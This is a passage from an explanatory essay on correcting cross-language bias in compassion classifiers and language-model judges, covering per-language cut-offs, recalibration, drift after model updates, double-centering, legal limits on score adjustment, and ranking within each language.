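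| No comparison between cultures | Avoids it | Avoids it | Avoids it if each classifier follows local readers | No single ranking |

The easiest correction is a separate cut-off for each language. For the classifier with the constant penalty, a platform that promotes English texts scoring above 0.50 should promote Persian texts scoring above 0.38, because both cut-offs correspond to a rating of 0.5. For the classifier with both problems, the matching Persian cut-off is 0.35, but a ranking that mixes the two languages would still place the warmest Persian texts too low.

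Recalibration converts every score into an estimated rating. When both problems are present, the formula for Persian is 0.5 + (score − 0.35)/0.50, so a Persian text that scores 0.50 gets an estimated rating of 0.80. Dividing by 0.50 also doubles the scatter from 0.15 to 0.30, compared with 0.19 in English. The Persian estimates are therefore right on average but less reliable than the English ones, and chance has more effect on which texts rank highest.

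The best evidence on recalibration comes from essay grading. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models grade 977 Portuguese essays and 11 of them grade 1,400 English ones. The models' grades correlated with human grades to a similar degree, from 0.47 to 0.56, but on the Portuguese essays the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale. Recalibrating with 30 to 100 human-graded essays removed most of the error that recalibration can remove. In the worst case, the share of false fails at a pass mark dropped from 56 to 10 percent. The models still disagreed about which essays were better, because recalibration doesn't change how each model ranks them.

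The correction also goes out of date when the model is updated. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and grades shifted in every pair, by up to 133 points. Rescoring the same 20 essays would have caught four of the five shifts. After recalibrating a compassion classifier, a developer should keep a fixed set of texts in each language and rescore them after every update.

Developers can't guess the correction from how common a language is online. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) gave language-model judges the same content in many languages, and their ratings differed across languages by about 0.4 to 0.5 points on a 1-to-5 scale. Hindi and Hebrew got the highest scores, while Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom. Developers also can't reuse a correction from another model. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), which covered 27 languages,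 writing the prompt in the language of the text raised some judges' scores and lowered others'.

Some corrections need no human labels, but they are more limited. *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026) describes one for scores from several judges in several languages. It uses double-centering, which subtracts each judge's average and each language's average, then adds back the overall average. The result is how far each judge departs from the others in a particular language. Suppose one judge's scores average 0.60 for both English and Persian texts, while another's average 0.70 for English and 0.50 for Persian. Removing these departures gives both judges averages of 0.65 for English and 0.55 for Persian. Both now score Persian texts 0.10 lower, but they could share a bias, so the calculation can't show whether the gap is real.

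Developers can also rescale scores so that every language has the same average and spread. This removes a constant penalty but also erases any real difference in compassion. Such adjustments may be illegal in some settings in the United States. Tay and colleagues note that the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits adjusting scores by race or sex when selecting people, and they think the ban probably covers adjusting a model's inputs in the same way. Companies would have to consider this if they screened job applicants' writing for compassion, or if they set separate cut-offs for speakers of African American Language and used race to identify them. Adjusting by the language of a text is simpler, because software can usually recognize Persian without any information about the writer.

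None of these adjustments can correct for a difference in meaning. The invented classifier gave the card about comforting memories 0.8 and the card about a heavy heart 0.5, but German readers prefer the card about a heavy heart. Any German cut-off low enough to accept that card also accepts the one about memories. Recalibration doesn't help either, because it keeps the cards in the same order.

Correcting how the classifier ranks comments requires labels from German readers. Labelling a collection the size of the bridging dataset (11,973 comments), with five judgements per comment, would take about 1,500 hours and cost about $27,000 at that project's top pay rate. The developer must also keep the German and American labels separate, because pooling them would average out the disagreement between the two groups.

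Separate classifiers match local readers' judgments best, but Tay and colleagues regard them as biased by definition because they measure each group by a different standard. They acknowledge the counterargument that different words can express the same quality, so treating the words identically would mean treating people unequally. For condolences, the counterargument seems stronger, because a Persian classifier that gives high scores to wishes and an English one that gives high scores to "I'm so sorry" could both be measuring concern. But a score of 0.7 means the same thing on both only if the two scales are linked, which requires the same anchors, vignettes or bilingual annotators as before.

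If nothing convincingly connects scores from different cultures, a platform can stop comparing them. It can rank messages separately within each language, such as Persian and English, then show each reader the list in their own language. Developers can train a chatbot in the same way, by comparing each reply only with other replies to the same message. A feed that mixes languages is harder, because the platform has to decide how many places each language gets. It could base that number on how many of its readers understand each language, which it can count without measuring compassion.
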